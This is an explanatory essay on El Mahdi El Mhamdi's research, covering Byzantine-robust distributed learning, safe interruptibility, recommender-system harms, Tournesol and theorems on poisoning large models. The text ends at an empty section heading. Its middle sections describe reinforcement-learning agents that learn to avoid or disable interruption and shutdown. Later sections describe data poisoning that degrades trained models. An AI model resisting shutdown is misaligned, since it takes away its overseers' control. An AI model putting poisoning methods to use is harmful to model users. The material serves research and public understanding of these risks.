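# El Mahdi El Mhamdi on present-day algorithmic harms as the central problem of AI safety

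## El Mhamdi's early research and the two meanings of AI safety

El Mahdi El Mhamdi is a machine learning researcher at École Polytechnique, an engineering school outside Paris. He holds that algorithms already running at large scale are an urgent safety problem, regardless of what machines may be able to do later. He first argued this about recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products each user sees, and then about very large models trained mostly on what users write and upload. He wrote much of this work with others, most often the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang, so his own statements need to be distinguished from joint ones.

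His doctoral thesis at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, was *Robust Distributed Learning* (2020), on how a learning system copes when some of its parts fail. An older biography, Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, lists him as an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google. The Google post was part-time, and he has since left it. He is now a professor at École Polytechnique, and in May 2026 the school's *Strengthening international research in IA with an Alliance Visiting Professorship* described two projects he had begun with Micah Goldblum of Columbia University, one on AI safety and one on training algorithms for language models. Sébastien Rouault, a co-author of several of his papers, co-founded the company Calicarpa in 2023, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Dr. Sébastien Rouault* (2025). Calicarpa develops software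 at the intersection of information security and machine learning.

### What "safety" covers

AI safety, taken broadly, is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, but people disagree about which harms it covers. Some include harm from any AI system, such as a video feed that pushes bad medical advice to millions of viewers today. Others mean mainly preventing the loss of human control over very capable AI, especially superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People who use the term in this narrower sense tend to treat the video feed as a problem for AI ethics. AI ethics is work on the moral and social effects of AI, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and concentrated power, usually from systems already in use.

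Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. A feed that maximises viewing time when its users would rather be well informed is already misaligned by this definition, but many people who work on alignment have future systems in mind.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive today, longtermists often conclude that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is very valuable, and some of them expect that risk to come largely from AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members work on future AI risk. The dispute over the meaning of "safety" is therefore partly about money and attention, because researchers who study social media feeds will have a harder time getting either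 if the word means preventing loss of control over future machines.

El Mhamdi's first papers don't fit well into this division. One line of work was about computers that send false results to a server. The other was about machines that learn to prevent people from stopping them, a problem he got from researchers worried about advanced AI.

### Learning with Byzantine participants

In computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) applied the idea to the training of machine learning models. Blanchard and El Mhamdi wrote it with Rachid Guerraoui, a professor at EPFL, and Julien Stainer.

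Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers, to reduce the model's error. The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the training algorithm takes a small step the opposite way. For a large model, companies split the work among many machines. A central server sends the current parameters to n worker machines, each worker estimates the gradient from its own sample of data, and the server combines the n estimates, takes the step and starts the next round. In 2017, the server usually combined the estimates by averaging them.

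If a server averages the gradients it receives, a single Byzantine worker can make the result any value it chooses. Suppose there are five workers and the model has one parameter, so each gradient is one number. Four honest workers report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average to about 1.1. To change the average to −10, the fifth worker multiplies −10 by five, subtracts the honest total of 4.3, and sends −54.3. The server then updates the model in the wrong direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack works, in any number of dimensions, against every rule that multiplies the workers' vectors by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up.

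The server could give the liar a weight of zero only if it knew which worker was lying. It could instead pick the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, but this works only against a single liar. Suppose five honest workers report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, and two liars collude. One sends −65.5, which brings the average of all seven values down to −10, and the other sends −10. Since the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, the server picks −10, whose sum is about 3,700, compared with more than 4,500 for any honest value.

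The authors' answer is a rule called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. The server first fixes f, the number of Byzantine workers it wants to withstand. For each vector it finds the n − f − 2 closest other vectors and adds up the squared distances to those alone. This sum is the vector's score, and the server uses the vector with the lowest score for its step. With five workers and one liar, each value is scored against its two nearest neighbours:

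| Value sent | Two nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| −54.3 | 0.8 and 1.0 | about 6,094 |

Krum picks 1.0. In the seven-worker example, the sacrifice achieves nothing because distant vectors no longer count toward any other vector's score. The liar at −10 now scores about 361, and every honest value scores under 0.3. A liar can still win in the five-worker case by sending a value such as 1.05, but that does the server no harm. The proof relies on the fact that a winning Byzantine vector must score at least as well as every honest one. Its distance from the true gradient can therefore be bounded using only distances between honest vectors.

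The guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 workers to withstand f Byzantine ones, so five workers can withstand one and seven can withstand two. The honest workers must draw their samples independently from the same pool of data, and the server must be reliable. The noise in the honest estimates must also be small relative to the gradient. With five workers, one of them Byzantine, the paper's formula requires the gradient to be more than about 4.2 times the typical error of an honest estimate. Larger samples per worker reduce that error, but the requirement gets hard to meet near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks. The guarantee holds even if the Byzantine workers know the rule, see everyone's vectors and coordinate.

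*Fall of Empires* (2019) proved that under certain conditions attackers can make Krum choose a vector that points against the true gradient. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analysed a slightly modified Krum that tolerates any number of Byzantine workers below half, with an error bound that loosens as their share approaches half. Choosing a single vector also wastes the work of the other honest machines, and the original paper already discussed repeating the selection to use several vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (February 2026) still studied this variant, called MultiKrum.

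In the preprint, the four authors gave stalled processes and biases in how data is spread across machines as practical causes of failure. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version published the same year, added attackers trying to compromise the whole system. The mathematics is the same for all of these, since a Byzantine worker may do anything. That generality later let El Mhamdi treat a troll farm and a software bug as one kind of problem. The 2017 work, however, is about machines in a distributed computation, and its introduction names image classification, financial prediction, medical diagnosis, gaming and driving as uses of machine learning.

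### Machines that learn to avoid interruption

The second line of research started from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong was also an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which announced the result in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Both institutes were known for their concern with advanced AI.

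They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In their example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it back in. These interruptions cut the average reward for carrying a box from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. An agent that learns from interruptions might also learn to disable the button used to shut it down.

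Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if, despite all past interruptions, it learns to act as if no one would ever interrupt it again. They proved that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, has this property as long as the agent keeps exploring. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. After each step, it updates the table using the best action available next, even if the agent takes a different one. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent takes, so a human who forces that action affects the estimates. A small change to the algorithm fixes this.

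The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had argued that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong showed that even an idealised agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and among the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence, placed the problem within corrigibility, the attempt to build advanced agents that let their makers correct them (*Interruptibility*, 2017).

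El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied several agents learning side by side. In their example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a narrow road. Adam, in front, often takes the wheel to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is too close behind. Bob's car learns to tailgate because this stops the interruptions, even though it incurs a small penalty for closeness. Adam still has full control of his car but is afraid to use it, so he can't slow down if it snows. Giving each car an algorithm that is safe for a single agent wouldn't help, since Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's.

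The older definition requires an agent to end up with the best possible policy, but such a policy may not exist when there are several agents, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore defined a weaker property, dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two conditions. Interruptions must leave the agents free to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Given the tables' current values, the situation and the action taken, the next update must also not depend on how likely interruptions are.

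Their first theorem concerns exploration. Early in training, an agent must sometimes ignore the button, or it would never see some situations. They therefore let the chance of obeying rise only slowly towards certainty. On one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, an agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. They describe these rates as a worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expect faster rates to work in practice.

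The remaining theorems depend on what the agents can observe. If every agent sees the actions of all the others, a rule such as Q-learning is enough. If each sees only its own actions, Q-learning fails, as a small game proves. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point when their choices match. Humans keep forcing the second agent to play 1, which it already chooses when it isn't exploring. If it explores by choosing at random on a fifth of its moves, it plays 0 a tenth of the time without interruptions, but only one time in a hundred when interruptions take effect on nine moves in ten. The first agent sees only that 0 rarely earns a point, so the interruptions affect what it learns even though it can't observe them.

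The fix is to signal to every agent, at each step, whether any of them has been interrupted. The agents then drop the interrupted steps from their training data. Deleting data can bias what an agent learns, but here an interruption doesn't depend on the outcome of the step, so the remaining data is a fair sample, though it may be small. If ten agents are each interrupted on a tenth of the steps, independently of one another, they discard about 65 per cent of all steps.

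The theorems apply to a finite number of situations and actions, fully visible to the agents, with values stored in tables. El Mhamdi and his co-authors left neural networks, which most practical systems use, to later work. They also conceded that interruptions can still push the agents towards one equilibrium over another, because they make some situations more frequent. In EPFL's *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, co-author Alexandre Maurer went beyond what the theorems show, saying the method would work however complicated the system was, even "with the Terminator". In the same article, El Mhamdi compared the deletion of data to the memory-wiping flash in *Men in Black*. He said such learning works well when mistakes have minor consequences, but for safety reasons it could not run the driverless shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion without human supervision.

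El Mhamdi and colleagues openly took their formal model of interruptions from Orseau and Armstrong, and their proof about exploration closely follows the earlier one. They also presented reinforcement learning as arguably the closest thing available for reasoning about artificial general intelligence. So in 2017 El Mhamdi was willing to work on a question raised by people worried about future AI, and to publish on it in their terms. But this is weak evidence that he shared their priorities. The worked example is a car in the snow, and the EPFL group's own additions came from distributed computing. They noted that Adam might be malicious, braking on purpose to teach Bob's car something dangerous, and that a safely interruptible system would withstand him as it would any other Byzantine operator.

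By the end of his doctorate, El Mhamdi was illustrating the same mathematics with a different example. In a research statement of December 2019, *Robust Distributed Learning and Robust Learning Machines*, and again in his thesis, he listed among learning systems the data centres whose machines together recommend content on a social network with a billion users. In the thesis, he also listed data poisoning, in which hackers plant false or harmful material in training data, first among the failures a system must survive. A month before the research statement, he and Hoang had published a book, *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, on how to make information processing at that scale beneficial.

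## 2019 to 2021: recommendation algorithms as the urgent case

*Le fabuleux chantier* (Hoang and El Mhamdi, 2019) is a book in French for people curious about AI but with no training in it. Its full title means "the fabulous endeavour to make artificial intelligence robustly beneficial". Shortly before publication, Hoang and El Mhamdi posted a chapter-by-chapter outline on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked readers what they had missed or got wrong. Both men signed the outline, and Hoang wrote most of the replies to comments.

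### Three theses and a change of title

The book's theses are that making AI beneficial is urgent, that it is a huge challenge, and that society should therefore help all sorts of talented people work on it.

The argument for urgency is mostly about YouTube and Facebook. Two billion people used YouTube for an average of half an hour a day, and its algorithm prompted about 70 per cent of views. The authors thought these recommenders were probably the most powerful AIs of the day, and blamed them for addiction, polarisation and junk news, among other things. Their gravest examples were the spread of anti-vaccine messages and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar, where the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims out of the country in 2017. They concluded from these cases that AI already kills, as an unintended side effect of maximising attention. They also thought that nobody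 could slow AI down by much, because money, politics and the hope of better medicine all push it forward, and that it was better to work on the systems with the most influence.

The challenge is partly about power. The authors distinguished making beneficial AIs from making AIs beneficial, which they thought was much harder. A researcher who designs a better recommender doesn't help YouTube's viewers until YouTube adopts it, and switching off the existing one would require persuading much of the company's board. They even argued that an off switch may be a flaw, since a hacker or a drunk or blackmailed engineer could press it. El Mhamdi's 2017 work on interruption had already allowed for a malicious operator, but it aimed to keep the switch usable.

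The rest of the challenge is deciding what the system should pursue. The authors invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Watch time is an obvious example. People who disagree must agree on a replacement, so the authors turned to voting. They wanted to aim for volitions, meaning what people would want to want, rather than declared preferences, which are biased and inconsistent. They admitted that there was little research on how to identify volitions.

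One commenter on the forum pointed out that even if both theses are right, it doesn't follow that all sorts of talent should join in. The commenter wrote that AI safety mostly needed academic researchers and had little to gain from becoming a hot topic in companies that do no AI research. Hoang replied that large technology companies had begun to discuss ethics, which he wanted to encourage, and that targeted discussions might not reach enough researchers.

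Most of the other objections were about tone, and nobody in the thread objected to treating YouTube as a safety problem. The authors had planned to call the book *AI kills*, which they admitted was clickbait, and readers feared it would turn the subject into a political fight. The authors dropped the title. A later commenter warned that calling an AI race inevitable in a popular book could encourage the race. Another reader wanted more about the good AI had done and less personification of what is only a function that makes predictions. Hoang called this fair, though he defended personification as useful for anticipating what some systems will do.

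### What the authors said about superintelligence

Accounts of the book differ on this. EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* described it as a book about algorithms already in use, and quoted El Mhamdi as saying that one can argue for the urgency of AI safety without invoking "far-fetched, sophisticated AI". He added that people worry about an AI nobody can switch off when millions already can't turn off their smartphones. The summary of a Swiss broadcast, Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), by contrast, describes superintelligence as something AI will doubtless soon become, and says the authors consider it a major issue.

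The authors' outline supports part of each account. In one chapter they argued that human-level AI had at least a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2025, a figure they called very conservative, and that this was enough to be "extremely worried". They added that the case for urgency didn't depend on this argument, so readers who doubted human-level AI could still accept the thesis. "At least 1 per cent" is a much weaker claim than "doubtless soon", and human-level AI is not yet superintelligence. Still, the chapters on goals draw heavily on people who write about superintelligence. They cover the orthogonality thesis, which is the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek similar means, such as staying switched on. In these chapters the authors also endorsed Yudkowsky's proposal to aim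 AI at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

The book El Mhamdi co-wrote in 2019 took both present and future concerns seriously but based its main argument on the present ones. This is consistent with his remark to EPFL, where he said only that the urgency of safety doesn't depend on advanced AI. He and Hoang also didn't separate safety from ethics. They introduced the book as one on AI safety, while the Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which they wrote mainly with the computer scientist Louis Faucon, called YouTube arguably the most important case of AI ethics.

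### From attention to harm

A recommender predicts how each user will respond to thousands of possible videos and shows the ones with the best predicted response. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, pointed out that popular recommenders optimise what is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent. Suppose the average viewer watches a careful video about a vaccine for four minutes and an alarming one for six. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will learn to show the alarming one more often, even though nobody at the company wants to frighten parents and the algorithm has no concept of a vaccine.

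People who make videos also adjust to the algorithm. Hoang (2020), in *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, cited a Facebook manager who said that when the company only removed posts that broke its rules, users began to write posts that stayed just within them, because those were likely to go viral. Facebook responded by recommending such posts less. Writing on the forum as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang called this a Byzantine environment, in which content creators adapt to every small change in the algorithm. Others cheat by using fake accounts to like and share what they want to spread.

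There is good evidence for the first step of this argument. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for users with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

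Misinformation can also spread without a recommender. In *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health*, Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020) noted that *Hold Up*, a French conspiracy film about COVID-19, went viral on Vimeo and through sharing, and that junk news circulates in WhatsApp groups. Their paper is more about opportunity than danger. They argued that an algorithm that can tailor videos to each viewer could also tailor health advice, and they urged health agencies to declare this a top priority.

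Removing bad videos would also do nothing about what El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues call mute news, meaning subjects that matter to many people's safety but get too little attention. A viewer who sees only true but trivial videos may never hear of a genocide abroad. Hoang thought this lack of attention might be a greater concern than fake news, and his remedy was to find the best videos and flood YouTube with them. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) gives as examples climate change, human rights violations, the safety of large algorithms, and COVID-19 in March 2020. The COVID-19 example is strange, because the pandemic led the news in much of the world for most of that month.

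As that example shows, calling a subject mute means judging how much attention it deserves, and people with different politics will disagree about that. It is easier to check whether recommenders reduce attention to news in general. Coddington and Lewis (2024), in *How YouTube's recommendations pull you away from news*, reported research suggesting that YouTube's do. But most news isn't about neglected dangers, so this only partly supports the claim.

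### Tens of millions a day

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors wrote that even if only 1 per cent of YouTube's recommendations concern vaccination, climate change or mental health, that makes tens of millions a day. The estimate can be reconstructed from the 6.8 billion daily views that Hoang cited. If 70 per cent of those come from recommendations, about 4.8 billion views a day are recommended, and 1 per cent of them is 48 million. Both percentages are rough. The 70 per cent goes back to a YouTube executive's remark in January 2018, which news reports at the time gave as a share of viewing time rather than views, and the 1 per cent is an assumption chosen to look low.

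The bigger problem is that the figure counts accurate and misleading videos alike. The 48 million include a doctor's explanation of how vaccines work as well as a video that calls them poison. The paper described all of these recommendations as "potentially life-endangering", but the calculation only shows that they are about sensitive subjects. Estimating harm would require knowing how many of the videos are misleading and how often a misleading video changes what someone does. If one in twenty were misleading, that would be 2.4 million a day. If one in 100,000 of those led a viewer to a bad medical decision, there would be 24 such decisions a day. Both rates are guesses, and changing either one tenfold would change the result tenfold.

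A weaker point still holds, which is that the algorithm makes an enormous number of choices in which a better or worse video was available. Hoang once tried to estimate how many lives such choices could save. In March 2020 he and other French YouTubers, 39 in all, released a joint video urging people to keep their distance, and it got half a million views. He assumed that 80 per cent of viewers were already careful and that the video persuaded half of the others, or 50,000 people. Projecting the epidemic over eight weeks, he estimated that the video had saved about ten lives, and that ten million views might have saved hundreds. He warned that the result was very sensitive to his assumptions.

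### Tournesol

Tournesol is a non-profit project that asks the public which videos recommendation algorithms should promote. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, started from the claim that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, since whoever controls the data can control the algorithm. They wanted to build a large, secure collection of human judgments that others could use to train algorithms.

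El Mhamdi is the last of the paper's sixteen authors and listed the Tournesol Association among his affiliations. The public-health paper he co-wrote credits the framework to Hoang. He did not co-write *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), which described the system that has computed the site's scores since September 2023. His clearest link to the design is the research on Byzantine participants, which the 2021 paper drew on to protect against malicious contributors.

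A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. The project asks for comparisons because people use rating scales differently. A strict mathematician might give three stars to a video that someone else would give five.

Solidago turns each person's comparisons into the set of scores that best explains them. Its model is a variant of one that statisticians devised in 1952, similar to the system that ranks chess players. Under the model, if a user's scores for two videos differ by *d*, the slider moves, on average, a fraction coth(*d*) − 1/*d* of the way to the higher-scoring video. This fraction is about *d*/3 for small gaps and approaches 1 for large ones. A mild penalty keeps scores from growing without limit. For someone who has compared only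 two videos, moving the slider halfway to one of them gives a gap of about 1.7, and moving it all the way gives a gap of 10. The system then puts different people's scores on a common scale, using the most active trusted users as a reference, and combines them.

Several rules limit what one account can do:

- **Trust.** An account gets full trust, a value of 1, if it has an email address from an institution where mass-producing accounts would be hard, such as the World Health Organization. Others can gain some trust when existing users vouch for them. If a fully trusted user turns malicious and vouches for a million fake accounts, which then vouch for one another, all this vouching can add at most 4 to the total trust in the system.
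- **Votes without trust.** Untrusted accounts still count a little. On any one video, the extra voting power they receive beyond their trust can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted vote. If the trusted votes add up to 30, the limit is 5.
- **Bounded pull.** When the system combines scores, adding one full vote can move a video's score by at most 0.1, however extreme the opinion. On the public scale from −100 to 100, that is about ten points for a video that starts at zero.

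The combined score is also closer to a 20th percentile than to an average, so a video that nearly everyone likes scores higher than one that half the contributors love and half detest. All this caution makes the scores less accurate. In simulations with mostly honest users, Hoang and colleagues got better scores when they loosened the limit on each vote.

By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. Each comparison involves two videos, so each video was compared about eleven times on average. This is a respectable volunteer effort, but it covers a tiny part of YouTube, which receives hundreds of hours of video every minute. The users chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public, and they mostly rate videos they think are good. As acknowledged in the public-health paper, identifying good videos will have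 little effect unless the large platforms use the results.

### What experiments have found

The public-health paper relied partly on a Facebook experiment by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. For a week, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from some of its 689,003 subjects, hiding each post with a probability of between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on the user. Hoang and colleagues understated this, describing it as a tiny change that removed 10 per cent of negative posts. People who saw fewer negative posts increased their use of positive words by only 0.06 percentage points, or six words in ten thousand.

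Much stronger interventions followed during the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics change the feeds of consenting users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, and gave a random group chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around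 the election, so the comparison group wasn't seeing the usual algorithm.

Newer experiments have found effects. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension, which didn't require the platform's permission. It used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days during the 2024 campaign, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The paper compares this shift to roughly three years of change in the United States. The finding is consistent with the 2020 results, because switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, some for the better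 and some for the worse, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only one.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, found another reason why switching an algorithm off may do little. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on moved people's views to the right on several issues and made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise policy issues that Republicans favour. Turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. If this holds generally, the 2020 studies removed the algorithm too late to undo its effects, and their null results are weaker evidence about its total influence than they first seemed. Even in this study, the algorithm did not make people more hostile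 to the other party.

The evidence on YouTube, the authors' main example, is less favourable to them. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the site and found that skewing its recommendations for nearly 9,000 people had little effect on their policy views. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reported a study which found that recommendations don't necessarily lead viewers towards extremism, possibly because YouTube changed its system in 2019. The authors may have been describing a worse algorithm than the one later researchers tested. Problems remain on particular subjects. The National Committee Against Smoking's *YouTube* (2026) described an audit in which recommendations could lead to pro-tobacco videos even after a viewer had watched prevention material,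 though an audit doesn't show what viewers do with the recommendations.

None of these experiments studied anything like the violence in Myanmar. They measure how users' opinions or posts change on average over days or months, whereas a massacre depends on what a small number of people do. If a ranking algorithm led one user in 10,000 to join in violence, researchers would expect about one such person in an experiment with 23,000 people, half of them exposed, and would almost certainly miss the effect. The same rate among the roughly 18 million people who used Facebook in Myanmar in 2018 would mean 1,800 people. An experiment also changes the feeds of only a few people while their neighbours and politicians keep the old ones, so it can't measure what happens when a whole country sees the same rumours.

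Neither the null results in America nor the two-point shift on X establishes whether Facebook was to blame in Myanmar. Other evidence is more direct. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred there. Amnesty International (2022), in *The Social Atrocity*, used internal company documents to argue that Facebook's algorithms had amplified that hatred. But the army planned and carried out the expulsions, and it also ran propaganda accounts. Nobody has been able to measure how many people would have lived if Facebook had ranked posts differently, so "AI kills" is a plausible but unquantified reading of what happened in Myanmar.

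## 2022 and 2023: the case against deploying large models, and the break with Google

El Mhamdi and his co-authors next used theorems, rather than counts of victims, to argue that a very large model trained on what people write and do online can't be both highly accurate and secure, whoever builds it. They first made the case in *SoK* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research. They revised the paper in 2023 as *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. It has eight authors, including Hoang, Guerraoui and Rouault, so its claims are joint ones. Most of the theorems come from earlier papers, and the conclusions drawn from them are more debatable.

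### From users' data to an average

The argument begins with the source of the training data. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books together have about 10 trillion. In a decade, a billion people who each type 300 words a day produce a hundred times as much text as all those books. A company that wants the most accurate model therefore has a strong reason to train on what users write, although nobody has checked it and some of it comes from fake accounts. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022.

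These data are also high-dimensional and heterogeneous. The largest models had over a trillion parameters, and a user's contribution to training is a vector with one number per parameter. Users differ in what they want a model to learn. Some would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Federer and others with Djokovic, and collecting more data won't resolve that disagreement. Each person also writes too little to fully reveal their habits, since writing 300 words a day for ten years produces only about a million.

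Training repeatedly averages these contributions, as in the distributed systems El Mhamdi studied in 2017. He and his co-authors therefore reasoned that secure training is at least as hard as secure averaging. In their simplest example, the task is to find the point with the smallest total squared distance to the users' vectors. That point is their average, so an algorithm that solved every learning problem securely would also have to compute a secure average.

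That result covers learning in general, but a company needs only one secure method for one kind of model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the result may not hold for specific models. They added only that they saw no clear reason why transformers, the design behind today's language models, would be a drastic exception.

A troll can post text but usually can't send a false gradient to the company's server. One answer to this was a proof that, for some simple models, an attacker can do anything with poisoned data that they could do with false gradients. The proof assumes that the model's error is convex, meaning roughly that it forms a single valley, which isn't true of neural networks. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) later closed part of this gap by showing that, in a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1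 per cent of a neural network's data can reduce it to random-level performance.

El Mhamdi and his co-authors accepted that secure learning is possible when most users are honest and their data are plentiful and alike, the setting in which Krum works. Their case against large models depends on honest users differing from one another.

### The privacy bound

Differential privacy is a guarantee that removing one person's data barely changes what an algorithm outputs. For every set X of possible outputs, it requires that

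P(output in X with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(output in X without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise, which makes the result less accurate. The paper adapts a theorem on how much accuracy any such algorithm must lose. If N users send vectors with d numbers each and a length of at most Δ, then for some data the average squared error is at least a constant times

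σ × d × Δ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴)

where σ depends on how strict the privacy guarantee is. The authors expected Δ to grow like the square root of d, which makes the bound roughly d²/N². They concluded that an accurate private model needs far more users than parameters. A model with a trillion parameters can't have that many, because there are only about 8 billion people.

The paper's approximation, d²/N², omits a logarithmic term that is about 640,000 for a trillion parameters. With a billion users, d²/N² is a million, but dividing by that term reduces it to about 1.6, leaving aside σ and the unspecified constant. By comparison, the squared length of a user's vector can be as large as a trillion. The paper doesn't include this calculation, which shows that the theorem doesn't establish a large error at the sizes the paper is concerned with.

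### The poisoning bound

The second theorem has a short proof. Suppose ten users each send a number between −9 and 9, and one of them is a poisoner, who sends false data to distort the model. Nine users send −9 and one sends 9. If the poisoner sent the 9, the honest users' average is −9. If the poisoner sent one of the −9s, the honest users are eight at −9 and one at 9, and their average is −7. The algorithm receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. Its best answer is −8, which is wrong by 1 in both cases, and any other answer is wrong by more than 1 in at least one of them.

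The general proof works the same way. Of N users, f are poisoners, and no vector is longer than Δ. Let N − f users send a vector of length Δ and the other f send its opposite. The poisoners could be those f users or f of the others, and the honest averages in these two cases are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. Every algorithm is therefore wrong by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of the cases. More computing power doesn't help, because the data don't show which users are the poisoners.

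In the paper's example, one user in a thousand is a poisoner and the model has 10¹² parameters. If Δ is the square root of the parameter count, or a million, the error is at least about 1,000 and its square at least about a million. The authors called one in a thousand extremely optimistic, given how many fake accounts exist.

The assumption that produces a squared error of a million also allows honest users' vectors to be a million units long. The error itself is 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of that length, a comparison the paper doesn't make. Spread evenly over a trillion parameters, it shifts each one by a thousandth of the typical difference between users. With a crude defence, in which the server shortens any vector longer than Δ and then takes a plain average, poisoners can move the result by at most 0.2 per cent of Δ, which is close to the theoretical limit. The theorem alone therefore doesn't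 show that the harm is large.

However, the radius may be the wrong point of comparison. El-Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out that near the end of training the honest vectors almost cancel out, although each can still be long. If the true average has a length of 200, an error of 1,000 can reverse its direction. The practical damage then depends on which of the model's answers change. A shift that may be harmless when spread thinly across all answers could do harm if it is concentrated on questions about vaccines.

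Both bounds are also worst-case results. They prove that every algorithm fails on some possible data, but real users don't divide into two camps of identical people with opposite views. The poisoning proof further assumes that the algorithm cannot otherwise tell who is honest, so reliably identifying the people who supply data would weaken the result. The authors recommended research on how to do this. But they also thought their model was too generous in one respect, because honest users write hate speech and misinformation too. The 2023 version added that generative AI makes fake accounts so easy to run that poisoners may no longer be a minority.

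### Fine-tuning and pre-prompting

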